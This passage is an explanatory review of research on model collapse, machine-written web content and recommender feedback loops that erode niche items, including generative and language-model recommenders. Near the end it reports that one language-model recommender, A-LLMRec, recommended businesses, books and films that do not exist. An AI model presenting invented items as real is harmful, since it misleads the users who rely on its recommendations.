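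Adding new human documents in every round stops the dilution. If half of each generation's training data is freshly written by people, 10% of whom express the minority view, that view's share settles at 5.1%. If only a tenth of the data is fresh, it settles at about 1%. These shares are roughly what the human documents contribute, since the model-written documents add almost nothing.

Biased selection has the same effect as a low temperature, as *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* shows for bell curves. With unbiased sampling and 100 samples per round, accumulation preserves on average about 98% of the original variance forever. If each round instead adds only the samples closest to some preferred target, the variance shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, even though the original data stay in the pool. A hospital could cause this by accident if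 it kept only the synthetic patient records that closely matched its own patients. It would throw out realistic records of people who are rare in that hospital.

### How little human data is enough?

In 2026 newspapers and technology sites reported that a tiny amount of human data might solve the problem. The June stories were based on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025). King's College London, where one of the three researchers works, announced in May that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases", and the headline of Caswell's (2026) article for Tom's Guide referred to "a simple fix".

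Jangjoo and colleagues studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models. Their main example is the Ising model, a physics model of a collection of switches that are each up or down. In each round, they drew M samples from the current model, added m samples from an outside source and fitted the next model to all of them. With no outside samples, the model in the simplest version ended up with every switch in the same position. With one outside sample per round, it never got stuck, and its parameters kept fluctuating in a stable pattern however large M was.

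The researchers add two qualifications that the publicity left out or played down. Whether outside data prevent collapse depends on the model and on where the data come from, and large neural networks work in a very different regime from the one the researchers analysed. The researchers did not measure how well the models represented rare content.

Their formula can nevertheless show what to expect in the simplest case, a model that learns only the share of one view. If 10% of people hold the view and each round includes one human document, the view's share of the model's output averages 10% in the long run, but it swings so widely that it spends nearly half the time below 1%. With 100 human documents per round, it usually stays within a few percentage points of 10%. The share stops clustering near zero only when the number of human documents per round exceeds 1/(2q), where q is the view's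 share among people. The threshold is five documents for a view held by one person in ten and half a million for a view held by one in a million. One human document per round can therefore prevent complete collapse without usefully protecting rare views.

These swings also develop slowly, over on the order of a million rounds if each model writes a million documents. The result therefore applies more to a loop's long-run behavior than to the next few generations of chatbots.

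Other recent theoretical results express the requirement as a ratio. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for a bell-curve model when synthetic data entirely replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) shows that training stays within a fixed distance of a stable state when the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. This distance, the Fisher–Rao metric, compares whole distributions. For a list of distinct views, it ranges from 0 to about 3.14, and deleting a view with a share of one in a million moves the distribution by only 0.002. A model could therefore stay well within the guaranteed distance while losing many such views.

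*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the largest safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, and advises developers to include a permanent core of human data in every round. Le's experiment on invented people suggests that even 30% fresh text in every generation can be too little to preserve facts about the more obscure of them.

The other study that attracted press attention, *ForTIFAI* by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), changes how a model learns from a given mixture of data. They noticed that a model gives unusually high probabilities to text it generated. In their training procedure, the model therefore learns only from tokens to which it gives a probability at or below a threshold, typically 0.9. In September, Parker (2026) reported in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that this method, published in *npj Artificial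 Intelligence*, lets models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

To test it, they trained models with about one billion parameters in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. They checked whether the models still preferred true continuations of the original paragraphs to false ones. Guessing would score 50%, and they defined failure as a score below 75%. On the data that the models had rewritten most often, ordinary training failed between the first and second rewriting, and the new method failed after three. The factor of 2.3 comes from this delay, although the paper's conclusion gives 1.7.

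The final scores improved less. After five rounds of rewriting Wikipedia text, the Llama model scored 71.4% on this test across all the data, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues argue that their method preserves the tail, and it shifts learning towards less predictable tokens. But they did not score rare facts separately from common ones, and their other measure, which compares how often each token occurs in the synthetic and the original text, depends mostly on common tokens. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that a related training method, the focal loss, left a self-trained model underconfident, and that a single change of temperature largely corrected this. Some of the apparent benefit of such methods could therefore come from flatter probabilities rather than recovered content.

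### How much of the web is machine-made?

The more synthetic text developers collect, the more it dilutes the human text they collect with it. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a public archive commonly used for training data. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35%.

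The two figures differ because most pages in a snapshot of the web are old, so a large machine-made share of new pages becomes a much smaller share of the total. The machine-made share also varies by type of site. In early 2026 it was about 9% on .com sites, 5% on .org sites, and around 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

The researchers identified AI text with Open Pangram, a language model trained as a detector. It scores each page from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI-written. They counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so the figures include pages that a person wrote and an AI edited. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably false alarms. If that rate still applies, the true figure for July 2026 is about 9%, or higher if the detector missed some AI text.

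Pew reports in its methodology that a more accurate commercial detector agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of pages, but two unrelated detectors would agree on about 90% by chance because most pages are human-written. The classification of any one page is therefore uncertain, though both detectors found a steady rise. Another weakness of the 35% figure is that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and these pages are not a random sample of the web.

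A separate study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026), still supports this. It sampled pages from the Internet Archive and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. Some higher estimates for the whole web seem too high. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025. That is close to Pew's figure for new pages but about three times its figure for all pages a year later.

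### What laboratories do with synthetic text

A developer's training data can contain far more or far less synthetic text than the web does, because developers filter what they collect, weight some sources more heavily and deliberately generate text of their own. Schaeffer and colleagues write that, as they understand common practice, the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human text from before AI content became widespread, and their filters have improved over time. Outsiders cannot calculate from this description how much synthetic text a given commercial model was trained on.

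An archive of human text makes accumulation possible, but an old archive lacks new slang, recent events and newer views. Even a current archive won't prevent dilution if the developer gives it little weight in the training mixture. Developers also train their models on output from one another's models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model trained only on another model's output can remain stable, provided all its sources, direct and indirect, are stable.

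*The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 language models to questions with many possible one-word answers. It traced one popular answer through the training of OLMo, a model whose training data are public. The word first appeared as OLMo's answer after fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example conversations. The examples included a small model-written program that returned the same word. But another model with synthetic reasoning in its ancestry gave some of the most unusual answers, so the effect of deliberate synthetic data depends on what the data contain and how developers use them.

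## How do recommenders that learn from their own suggestions affect niche items?

Developers retrain a conventional recommender on fresh human choices in every round, but people choose mostly among the items it has shown them. An item that nobody sees gets no plays, so the next model's training data contains no evidence that anyone would like it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this as exposure bias.

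A recommender that learns from its own suggestions corrects some errors, but it can keep underrating an item that it has stopped showing. Suppose a service has one free slot and two candidates, a hit that 5% of users play when they see it and a ghazal that 8% would play. The service has shown the ghazal only 25 times and counted one play, so it estimates a rate of 4% and gives the slot to the hit. Unless it sometimes shows the ghazal anyway, it collects no new data and the estimate stays at 4%. A song with a true rate of 8% gets at most one play in 25 showings about 39% of the time. After 1,000 showings, the chance that it would still look worse than the hit is below one in a thousand.

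If the service had overestimated the ghazal, it would have shown it more often, and the new data would have revealed the mistake. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and they are most common among items with little data. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even perfect estimates would not make exposure equal, because ranking concentrates attention at the top of the list.

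As in model collapse, items that are rare in one round's data tend to become rarer in the next. The losses are easier to reverse, though, because a song that drops out of the recommendations stays in the catalogue, where users can still search for it. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, notes that a feedback loop exists only to the extent that a recommender learns from responses to its own output. Searching and browsing add other data. Users can also ignore suggestions they dislike, which gives the system information it could not have generated itself. However, if developers retrain only on recent data, old plays stop counting, much as human text disappears from a language model's training data when each generation's data replaces the last.

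A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that a recommender can stay stuck until something outside the loop intervenes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random group of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use rose 14.75% during the campaign week instead of falling, and total use rose 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended, and the recommender kept giving more weight to related content.

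Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Celebrity videos are not niche overall, but they were rare in these users' feeds, and one extra showing may have been enough to change that.

### Early models of the loop

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar used a theoretical model and simulations to show how recommenders can make popular products more popular and unpopular ones less so. Common recommenders relied on sales and ratings, so they could not suggest a product with few of either, even if customers would have rated it highly. Fleder and Hosanagar also found that each person's purchases can become more varied while total sales become more concentrated, because recommenders lead people to products that are new to them, but often to the same ones as everyone else. Researchers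 later called this the diversity paradox.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommenders that learn from choices they have already influenced. Users became more alike than they would have with suggestions that best matched their tastes, without a matching increase in how much they enjoyed their choices. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit that reproduces this work, isolates the effect of the loop by comparing a model trained once with one retrained repeatedly. Its simulated users pick one item per round, knowing only roughly how much they would enjoy each item, and an item's position in the list affects how much attention they give it.

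Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ran a similar loop on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and found that popularity bias grew over time. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes another loop that can occur without any change in the algorithm. People tend to behave like the majority, which makes the data more uneven and increases the majority's influence on later users.

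### Two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm

Many earlier simulations used ratings instead of purchases or plays, never retrained the recommender, or tested few algorithms. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid all three limitations in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They used 2018 to 2020 purchase histories volunteered by American Amazon customers, and Last.fm listening records from 2006 to 2008. After removing irregular users, they had 1,021 people and 1,448 items from Amazon, and 366 people and 9,254 artists from Last.fm. The Amazon items appear to be types of product, such as coffee, so the simulation cannot show what happens to an obscure coffee brand.

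Barlacchi and colleagues trained eight recommendation algorithms, none built on a language model, on real data and then simulated two years of choices. Each day, a simulated user made as many choices as the real person had made that day. For each choice, the user either took an item from the algorithm's list of 20 or chose independently. The researchers set the delegation share, which is the fraction of logged choices that an AI made or shaped, to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. They call it the adoption rate.

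Independent choices came from a set in which 40% of the items were popular with everyone, 40% were the user's own past favourites and 20% were random items new to the user. The researchers retrained the algorithm on the accumulated choices at the end of each of the 24 months. After the first year, they kept only the original data and the latest 12 months of choices. They ran every combination five times.

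On Amazon, the collective Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally purchases are spread across items, generally rose with the delegation share, the fraction of items that users took from the recommender's lists. The SpectralCF algorithm caused the largest increase. After two years, the coefficient was 0.71 if users ignored its recommendations and 0.95 if they took every item from its lists. The coefficient would be 0.71 if 420 of the 1,448 items shared all purchases equally, and 0.95 if only 72 did. In one set of examples, as the delegation share rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, increased by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

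Users' purchases also became more alike. Barlacchi and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of users by dividing the number of items both had bought by the number at least one had bought. The average overlap more than doubled between no delegation and full delegation for SpectralCF and two other algorithms, BPR and DCN-V2.

These three algorithms recommended very little of the catalogue from the start. In the initial test on Amazon data, SpectralCF suggested 1.7% of the items, DCN-V2 4.1% and BPR 7.5%, while the other five algorithms each suggested between 39% and 71%. A recommender that suggests only about 25 of 1,448 items will concentrate purchases as soon as people follow it, even without retraining. Barlacchi and colleagues retrained the algorithm in every run, so their results do not show how much of the concentration came from the feedback loop. SGL had the widest coverage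 on Amazon and was also the most accurate algorithm by most measures, so broad coverage did not require a loss of accuracy.

The changes on Last.fm were much smaller. User similarity rose by at most 15%, and the most popular artists gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them. ItemKNN, the method based on shared audiences, raised consumption of niche items on both datasets, and on Last.fm it brought niche artists new listeners. In the earlier Last.fm simulation by Lesota and colleagues, ItemKNN also preserved the share of local music better than a neural method did.

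One likely reason is that such methods usually measure similarity by dividing the number of listeners two artists share by the square root of the product of their audience sizes. If an artist has two listeners and both also play an artist with eight listeners, the similarity is 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.5. Two artists with 100 listeners each and 40 in common score only 0.4, so the obscure artist can outrank the famous one. Developers often lower similarity scores based on very few people, but Barlacchi and colleagues' version had this correction set to zero. A service that uses the correction might not see the same benefit for niche items.

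### The diversity paradox

After two simulated years, users who followed recommendations more often had generally spread their consumption more evenly over the items in their histories. The difference was small on Amazon and large on Last.fm. Using the Amazon data, most of the same researchers had earlier concluded in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) that the loop broadens individual purchases, mainly among medium and heavy buyers. The 2026 paper revises that conclusion. When the researchers held the delegation share constant and followed users from month to month, individual diversity fell at every share and with every algorithm.

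The two findings are compatible because the delegation share mainly affects the level of diversity, not the direction of change. Suppose the average individual Gini coefficient rises over two years from 0.50 to 0.60 when users rarely follow recommendations, and from 0.40 to 0.50 when they usually do. Choices in both groups have become less diverse, but a researcher who compares only the final figures will conclude that recommendations make choices more diverse.

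The decline also occurred when the delegation share was zero, so recommendations cannot be its only cause. Even when the simulated users choose independently, popular items and old habits reinforce themselves, because each month the program rebuilds the users' options partly from what is popular and partly from what they have chosen before.

A user's individual Gini coefficient can rise even when they try more items, because Barlacchi and colleagues calculate it only over items the user has already consumed. Suppose a listener has played ten artists once each, which gives a coefficient of 0 and an effective number of 10. Later, the listener has played those ten artists 20 times each and 40 new artists once each. The coefficient has risen to 0.63, but the effective number has doubled to about 20. The simulations therefore show that consumption became more uneven within each user's history,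 but they do not establish that users consumed less variety.

A lower individual Gini coefficient can also be misleading. On Last.fm, it was lower when users followed SpectralCF, but the researchers attribute this to users spreading their plays differently among artists they already knew.

### What the simulated users cannot do

When a simulated user follows a recommendation in Barlacchi and colleagues' model, the program picks one of the 20 listed items with a probability proportional to the algorithm's score, so the choice adds no new information about what the user likes. At a delegation share of 1, every item added to the log comes from the algorithm's top 20. This resembles training a language model on its own output with the tail cut off. The Gini coefficient of 0.95 comes from this extreme case, and real users would reject some of the recommended items.

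The independent choices also depend little on personal taste. The formula for an item's appeal combines its general popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise, but has no term for how much a particular user likes a particular item. Taste affects these choices mainly because the options include the user's past favourites. A simulated ghazal fan who has not yet found any ghazals therefore has no reason to look for them. Simulated users also cannot stop buying, leave the service or hear about an artist from a friend.

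Evidence from real listeners conflicts with part of the Last.fm result. In the simulation, the listening of users who relied more on algorithms was more evenly spread. But an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, cited by Holtz and colleagues, found that people's self-directed listening was more diverse than their algorithmic listening, and that people whose listening became more diverse did so by relying less on algorithms. The Spotify study cannot establish cause and effect, because people who want variety may be more inclined to search for music themselves.

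### Field experiments

The results of field experiments depend heavily on what researchers compare a recommender with. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, compared recommendations with none. For two weeks in August 2013, the Canadian website of a large retailer randomly assigned a tenth of its visitors to see products that people with similar viewing histories had viewed. Another tenth saw recommendations based on purchases, and the rest saw neither kind of recommendation. The experiment covered 1.14 million people and about 82,000 products.

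Both recommenders made sales more concentrated, and the one based on purchases had the larger effect. Visitors who saw recommendations from either one bought about 5% more items per person than visitors who saw none. Niche products sold more, but sales of popular products grew faster, so niche products lost market share. For example, if niche sales rise from 100 to 105 and popular sales from 1,000 to 1,200, the niche share falls from 9.1% to 8.0%. Small producers may welcome the extra sales, but a recommender that learns from relative popularity is then more likely to favour popular products.

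Individual diversity did not fall, which matches the paradox Fleder and Hosanagar had described. Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations led people to explore new kinds of products, but that similar people explored the same ones. But most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, so the experiment gives limited evidence about how varied each person's purchases were. The algorithms belonged to the same family as ItemKNN, which had lifted niche items in the simulations, so a recommender's type alone does not determine its effect.

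In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) found the opposite pattern on Spotify. In spring 2019, they studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. One group saw ten podcasts that a neural network had chosen based on their music listening, and the other saw the ten podcasts most popular with others of the same age group, gender and country. Personal recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, those with personal recommendations had less diverse listening across categories, with average entropy 11.5% lower, but a measure of the differences between listeners was 6% higher.

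Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with the retail experiment to different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The different comparison groups probably matter too, because a list of popular podcasts steers everyone in a demographic group towards the same ten programmes. Almost any personal list will make listeners less alike than that. Holtz and colleagues measured diversity across only 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, so a switch from a famous crime podcast to an obscure one would not have counted. They also kept the recommendations fixed, so there was no feedback loop.

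A much larger experiment compared a modern recommender with a slightly older version of itself. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, analysed data from 8.56 million subscribers, collected between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced over 60 days. None of these changes was designed to favour less popular titles.

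The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all titles. It equals the probability that two random plays are of the same title. The improvements reduced the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Subscribers also watched slightly more, and the number of different titles they played rose by 1.2%.

The index squares each title's share, so very small shares barely affect it, and it could fall even if niche titles lost their entire audience. Aridor and colleagues therefore also divided the titles into the most popular 5%, the least popular half and those in between. The top titles lost share and the middle group gained most of it, while the share of the bottom half hardly changed.

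They explain this with a model in which the recommender shows each user the title they would most enjoy if it can identify it, and a hit otherwise. Suppose that title is moderately popular for 30% of users and obscure for 2%. If the recommender's success rate rises from 60% to 65% for the first group, moderately popular titles' share of all recommendations rises by 1.5 percentage points. If its success rate doubles from 10% to 20% for the second group, obscure titles' share rises by just 0.2 points. A recommender can become much better at serving people with niche tastes while niche titles remain a very small share of all recommendations.

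Other Netflix research suggests that older methods were worse for variety. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of viewers' choices to estimate the effects of replacing Netflix's recommender. Recommendations based on popularity would reduce engagement by 12%, and matrix factorization, a standard method from the 2000s, would reduce it by 4%. Both would make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and add little diversity. Results from a shop in 2013 may therefore be a poor guide to mature video services today, though the evidence for the modern system comes from the company that runs it.

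### What could overturn the simulations

None of the three recommender comparisons tests the feedback loop directly. Lee and Hosanagar's recommenders were retrained every three days, so they went through only four or five rounds in two weeks. More than three quarters of the site's visitors also saw no recommendations. The Netflix experiment compared two versions of a recommender, not a service with the loop and one without it. About 80% of viewing on Netflix starts from recommendations, so the loop could be strong there, but some of those viewers would have found the same titles on their own.

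Ordinary experiments can also hide the loop's effect. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that people in a control group are never fully isolated from the choices of people in the treatment group. If both groups' choices are used to train a shared model, the loop affects both groups, and comparing them will miss some of the effect.

To test the simulations directly, a service would have to divide its users into separate populations, each with its own log and model, and retrain the models for a year or more. One model would learn from responses to its own suggestions, and another only from choices people made independently. If niche items kept the same share of plays in both populations, the simulations would be wrong about that service. If concentration rose briefly and then leveled off because users skipped poor suggestions and searched for what they wanted, the simulations would be wrong about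 the size of the effect. If the gap between the populations kept growing, the simulations would be right about a long-term effect that experiments lasting two weeks or two months could easily miss.

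## Do recommenders built on language models lose more of the long tail?

Recommenders built on language models can lose niche items in new ways, but researchers have not established that they lose more than older recommenders do. The most direct comparison is a simulation with artificial users, and its result depends on whether one counts product categories or individual products.

A language model can write user profiles for a recommender, generate extra training data or name the items to recommend. A generative recommender generates, piece by piece, the code that identifies the next item, as a language model generates text.

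### Items as codes

Many older recommenders give each item an arbitrary number and learn about it only from the interaction log. A generative recommender gives each item a short sequence of codes, often based on its description. TIGER, a well-known design, turns the description into a list of numbers and finds the closest match in a table, which gives the first code. The second code corrects the remaining error, and the third corrects what is left after that. With three tables of 256 entries each, 768 codes can identify nearly 17 million items.

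Similar items tend to share the first part of their codes. Suppose a ghazal has the code 41–7–203. Its probability is a product, like that of a singer's name in a chatbot's answer:

P(ghazal) = P(41) × P(7 after 41) × P(203 after 41 and 7)

If the model gives 41 a 1% probability of being the first code, all the items whose codes begin with 41 share that 1%. If a model rarely generates a first code, it may therefore seldom recommend anything from a whole section of the catalogue.

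Generative recommenders often fail to recommend new items, although their codes should help with new and obscure ones. ItemKNN cannot recommend a song that nobody has played, whereas a generative recommender can work out the song's code from its description and might generate that code for fans of similar songs. But Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GenRecEdit*, found that accuracy on items added after training can drop almost to zero. The models often generated the first part of a new item's code correctly, then completed it with a sequence they had seen in training, so they recommended older items from roughly the right part of the catalogue.

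### How the search for items drops the tail

A generative recommender usually produces its list of recommendations with beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step. The probability of a partial code is the sum of the probabilities of all the items whose codes begin with it, so whether the search keeps an item also depends on how probable the other items with the same partial code are.

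For example, suppose 100 songs whose codes start with A have a probability of 0.5% each, and 45 songs whose codes start with B have 1% each. A ghazal has 4%, but all the songs whose codes start with C, including the ghazal, total only 5%. A search that keeps the two most likely partial codes will keep A (50%) and B (45%) and drop C, even though the ghazal is more likely than any remaining song.

In October, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*. They tested two recommenders, TIGER and MiniOneRec, on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. MiniOneRec is built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They defined the tail as the least frequent 80% of items. In each test, they hid the item a user had chosen next and checked whether the recommender could find it.

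When the hidden item came from the tail, the beam search included it in its 50 results only 5% to 12% of the time. Keeping 75 candidates instead of 50 helped little. For industrial and scientific products, the wider search found 66 more of the 2,622 hidden tail items, but the number that reached the top ten fell from 96 to 95.

The recommender also fails at ranking. To test ranking separately, the researchers skipped the search and gave the model 25 extra tail items per user, chosen because past users had often combined them with items in that user's history. For industrial and scientific products, these extras included 135 of the hidden items, but the model ranked none of them in the top ten.

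Huang and colleagues also report that 99.97% of the tail items in this dataset share their first code with at least one popular item. This is not very surprising, because popular items make up a fifth of the catalogue, and a random group of 20 items would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. Sharing a code with a popular item may even help a niche item get past the first step of the search. The overlap matters mainly for remedies, because a developer who raises the probability of a first code to help a niche item will also promote the popular items that share it.

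Low demand may justify leaving out some items, but it does not explain all of the loss. When Huang and colleagues added the 25 extra items and also counted past combinations in the ranking, the hit rate for tail items rose by 2.5 to 13.3 percentage points. The overall hit rate rose in three settings and stayed the same in one. They did not retrain the models, which could already score the niche items, so "forget" in the paper's title is too strong a word for this loss of exposure.

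The extra evidence is the kind that ItemKNN uses. Ranking tail items by this evidence alone put about a quarter of the missed ones from Last.fm in a user's top 50, but only 8% to 10% of those from Amazon. An older method like ItemKNN would therefore find some of the tail items that a generative recommender misses, but most would remain hard to find.

### How attention can magnify popularity

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, propose a further cause in the transformer networks behind most language models. Before a transformer generates the next code, its attention mechanism gives every code in the user's history a relevance score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^score. If code h occurs n_h times with score z_h, its share of the attention is

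n_h × e^(z_h) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all codes in the history

If two codes have equal scores, and one occurs six times and the other four, they get 60% and 40% of the attention. If the more common code's score is 0.5 higher, its share rises to 71%.

Han and colleagues argue that training tends to create such a difference. Early in training, the model learns each code with a strength proportional to the code's frequency, so common codes get a head start. Developers often stop training when the average error stops falling. Rare codes contribute little to that average, so training may end before they catch up.

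The proof covers a single attention unit with a simplified training goal, and it assumes that the head start lasts until the end of training. It therefore describes a plausible cause but doesn't show how large the effect is in a working recommender. The same argument applies within one user's history, where the model could overstate the main interest at the expense of minor ones.

Many transformers also give recent choices more weight. Han and colleagues prove that strengthening a common method of encoding order never shifts attention towards older choices. Someone who plays pop every day and ghazals every few months could therefore be recommended fewer ghazals even if their taste has not changed.

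### When an AI makes the choice

Conventional recommenders influence people's choices, but AI assistants increasingly make some of those choices themselves. Han and colleagues point to Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, the shopping features in ChatGPT, and Spotify's AI DJ, which selects what to play next. If a platform logs the resulting purchases and plays like any others, its next recommender will learn from an AI's choices as if they reflected human taste.

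Han and colleagues model this by grouping similar situations into contexts, such as the moment after a user has played three ghazals. In each round, the log records n choices for a context. People make some of them independently, and the previous model makes the rest by drawing items according to the probabilities it assigns them. The next model learns each item's share of that log exactly. Concentration, S, is the probability that two random choices are the same item, as in the Netflix experiment. Han and colleagues prove that S keeps rising from round to round if people's own choices vary.

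They do not emphasise where the rise stops, but we can calculate it from their model. Let S₀ be the concentration of people's independent choices and a the delegation share, and suppose people make fresh independent choices in every round. Now pick two entries from a log at random, putting the first back before drawing the second. With probability 1/n they are the same entry, so they match. With probability a² − a/n they are two different entries that the AI chose, and they match with the previous round's probability, S. In all other cases they match with probability S₀. The expected concentration in the next round is therefore

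1/n + (a² − a/n) × S + (1 − 1/n − a² + a/n) × S₀

Concentration stops rising when this equals S, which gives

S − S₀ = (1 − S₀) / (n(1 − a²) + a)

The table shows the result for S₀ = 0.10, the concentration of ten equally popular items.

| Delegation share | Final concentration, 100 choices per round | Final concentration, 10,000 choices per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
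| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 100 choices per round, delegating half of them barely changes concentration. Delegating 99% raises it to 0.40, equivalent to two and a half equally popular items. With 10,000 choices, delegating 99% has little effect because 100 choices are still independent. When delegation is high, the number of independent choices matters far more than their percentage. A platform collects fewer choices from people with unusual tastes, so their contexts are the most likely to have too few independent choices.

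Full delegation eventually leaves one item in each context, but this can take thousands of rounds of retraining. With 100 choices per round, concentration gets halfway to 1 after about 70 rounds, compared with about 7,000 rounds for 10,000 choices.

These figures depend on two assumptions that may be too favourable. The first is that each round uses a new set of independent choices. Han and colleagues' detailed proof reuses a single set in every round, so any accident in that set persists. With 100 choices per round, reusing the set gives final values of about 0.12 for a delegation share of 0.5 and 0.23 for 0.9, instead of 0.11 and 0.15. The second assumption is that the AI draws items in proportion to their probabilities, so a niche item's expected share never changes and only chance can remove it. A recommender that always suggests the likeliest items would push niche ones out much faster,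 just as a low sampling temperature does in text.

An outside shopping agent could have a different effect, because its choices need not come from the platform's own model. Han and colleagues cite research showing that such agents can favour products in certain positions on the screen even when the alternatives are comparable. If an agent makes 90% of the choices and never picks a certain item, that item keeps a tenth of the share it would have if people made all the choices. This happens in the first round, without any retraining.

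### What the simulations found

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two older sequential ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec. The older two predict the next item from a user's history by scoring individual items. A language model simulated 4,905 shoppers for office products and 19,412 for toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper saw five products and picked one. The researchers then retrained the recommender on the log with these choices added.

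They conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing what people see. For office products, the results mostly support this. The generative recommenders showed a wider range of categories, and different shoppers' lists had less in common. At the end, two lists overlapped by an average of 22% for SASRec, 14% for Mamba4Rec, 11% for TIGER and 6% for OneRec.

For toys and games, the conclusion depends on the measure. The table shows the Gini coefficient of exposure and the final overlap between shoppers' lists.

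| Recommender | Gini, first round | Gini, last round | Final overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (older) | 0.60 | 0.91 | 5.0% |
| Mamba4Rec (older) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 3.7% |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.4% |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 5.7% |

Exposure became more concentrated under all four recommenders. Concentration rose least under the generative recommenders, but it was already high at the start, and they ended with higher Gini coefficients than the older recommenders. OneRec also ended with the greatest overlap between shoppers, but its lists covered a wide range of narrow product categories throughout the simulation. A recommender can show a few popular products from many categories, which gives shoppers variety but does not help makers of obscure products.

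Some of the narrowing is visible in the codes. For office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Variety in the third code fell much less, so TIGER was still choosing different products, but from fewer and fewer regions.

Larger models kept more of these regions in use. After 15 rounds on toys and games, a version of OneRec with three billion parameters still used 129 of the 256 first codes and 233 of the third codes, while a version with half a billion parameters used 63 and 70. This suggests that small models lose access to niche content sooner, but the difference was smaller for office products.

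How developers create the codes can also affect variety. When Yang and colleagues based them on purchasing patterns instead of product descriptions, TIGER used fewer distinct codes for office products, possibly because popularity influenced the codes from the start. For OneRec on toys and games, the purchase-based codes preserved more variety than the description-based ones. The researchers ran each setting only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also did not calibrate their artificial shoppers, which could not reject all five products, against real ones.

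*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested other ways of using language models. Cold-Item Aug uses a language model to predict which of two products without any customers a user would prefer, then adds the prediction to the training data of a conventional recommender. LLMRec uses a language model to write profiles of users and items. A-LLMRec uses one to make the recommendations directly.

The researchers ran all three on films, books and Yelp's business listings for five periods, treating the recommendations as the users' choices and retraining after each period. They measured the popularity gap, the difference between the average popularity of the recommended items and that of the items people had actually chosen. With LLMRec, and even with Cold-Item Aug, which is meant to help items with no customers, the recommended items were on average more popular than people's actual choices on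 all three datasets, and the gap generally grew over time.

A-LLMRec kept the gap about the same or slightly reduced it. Park and colleagues suggest this could be partly because it invented items. About 4% of the films, 7% of the books and 13% of the Yelp businesses it recommended did not exist, including a restaurant called "BistroChili's". If an invented business counts as having no customers, it lowers the average popularity of a list without giving any real niche business more exposure.

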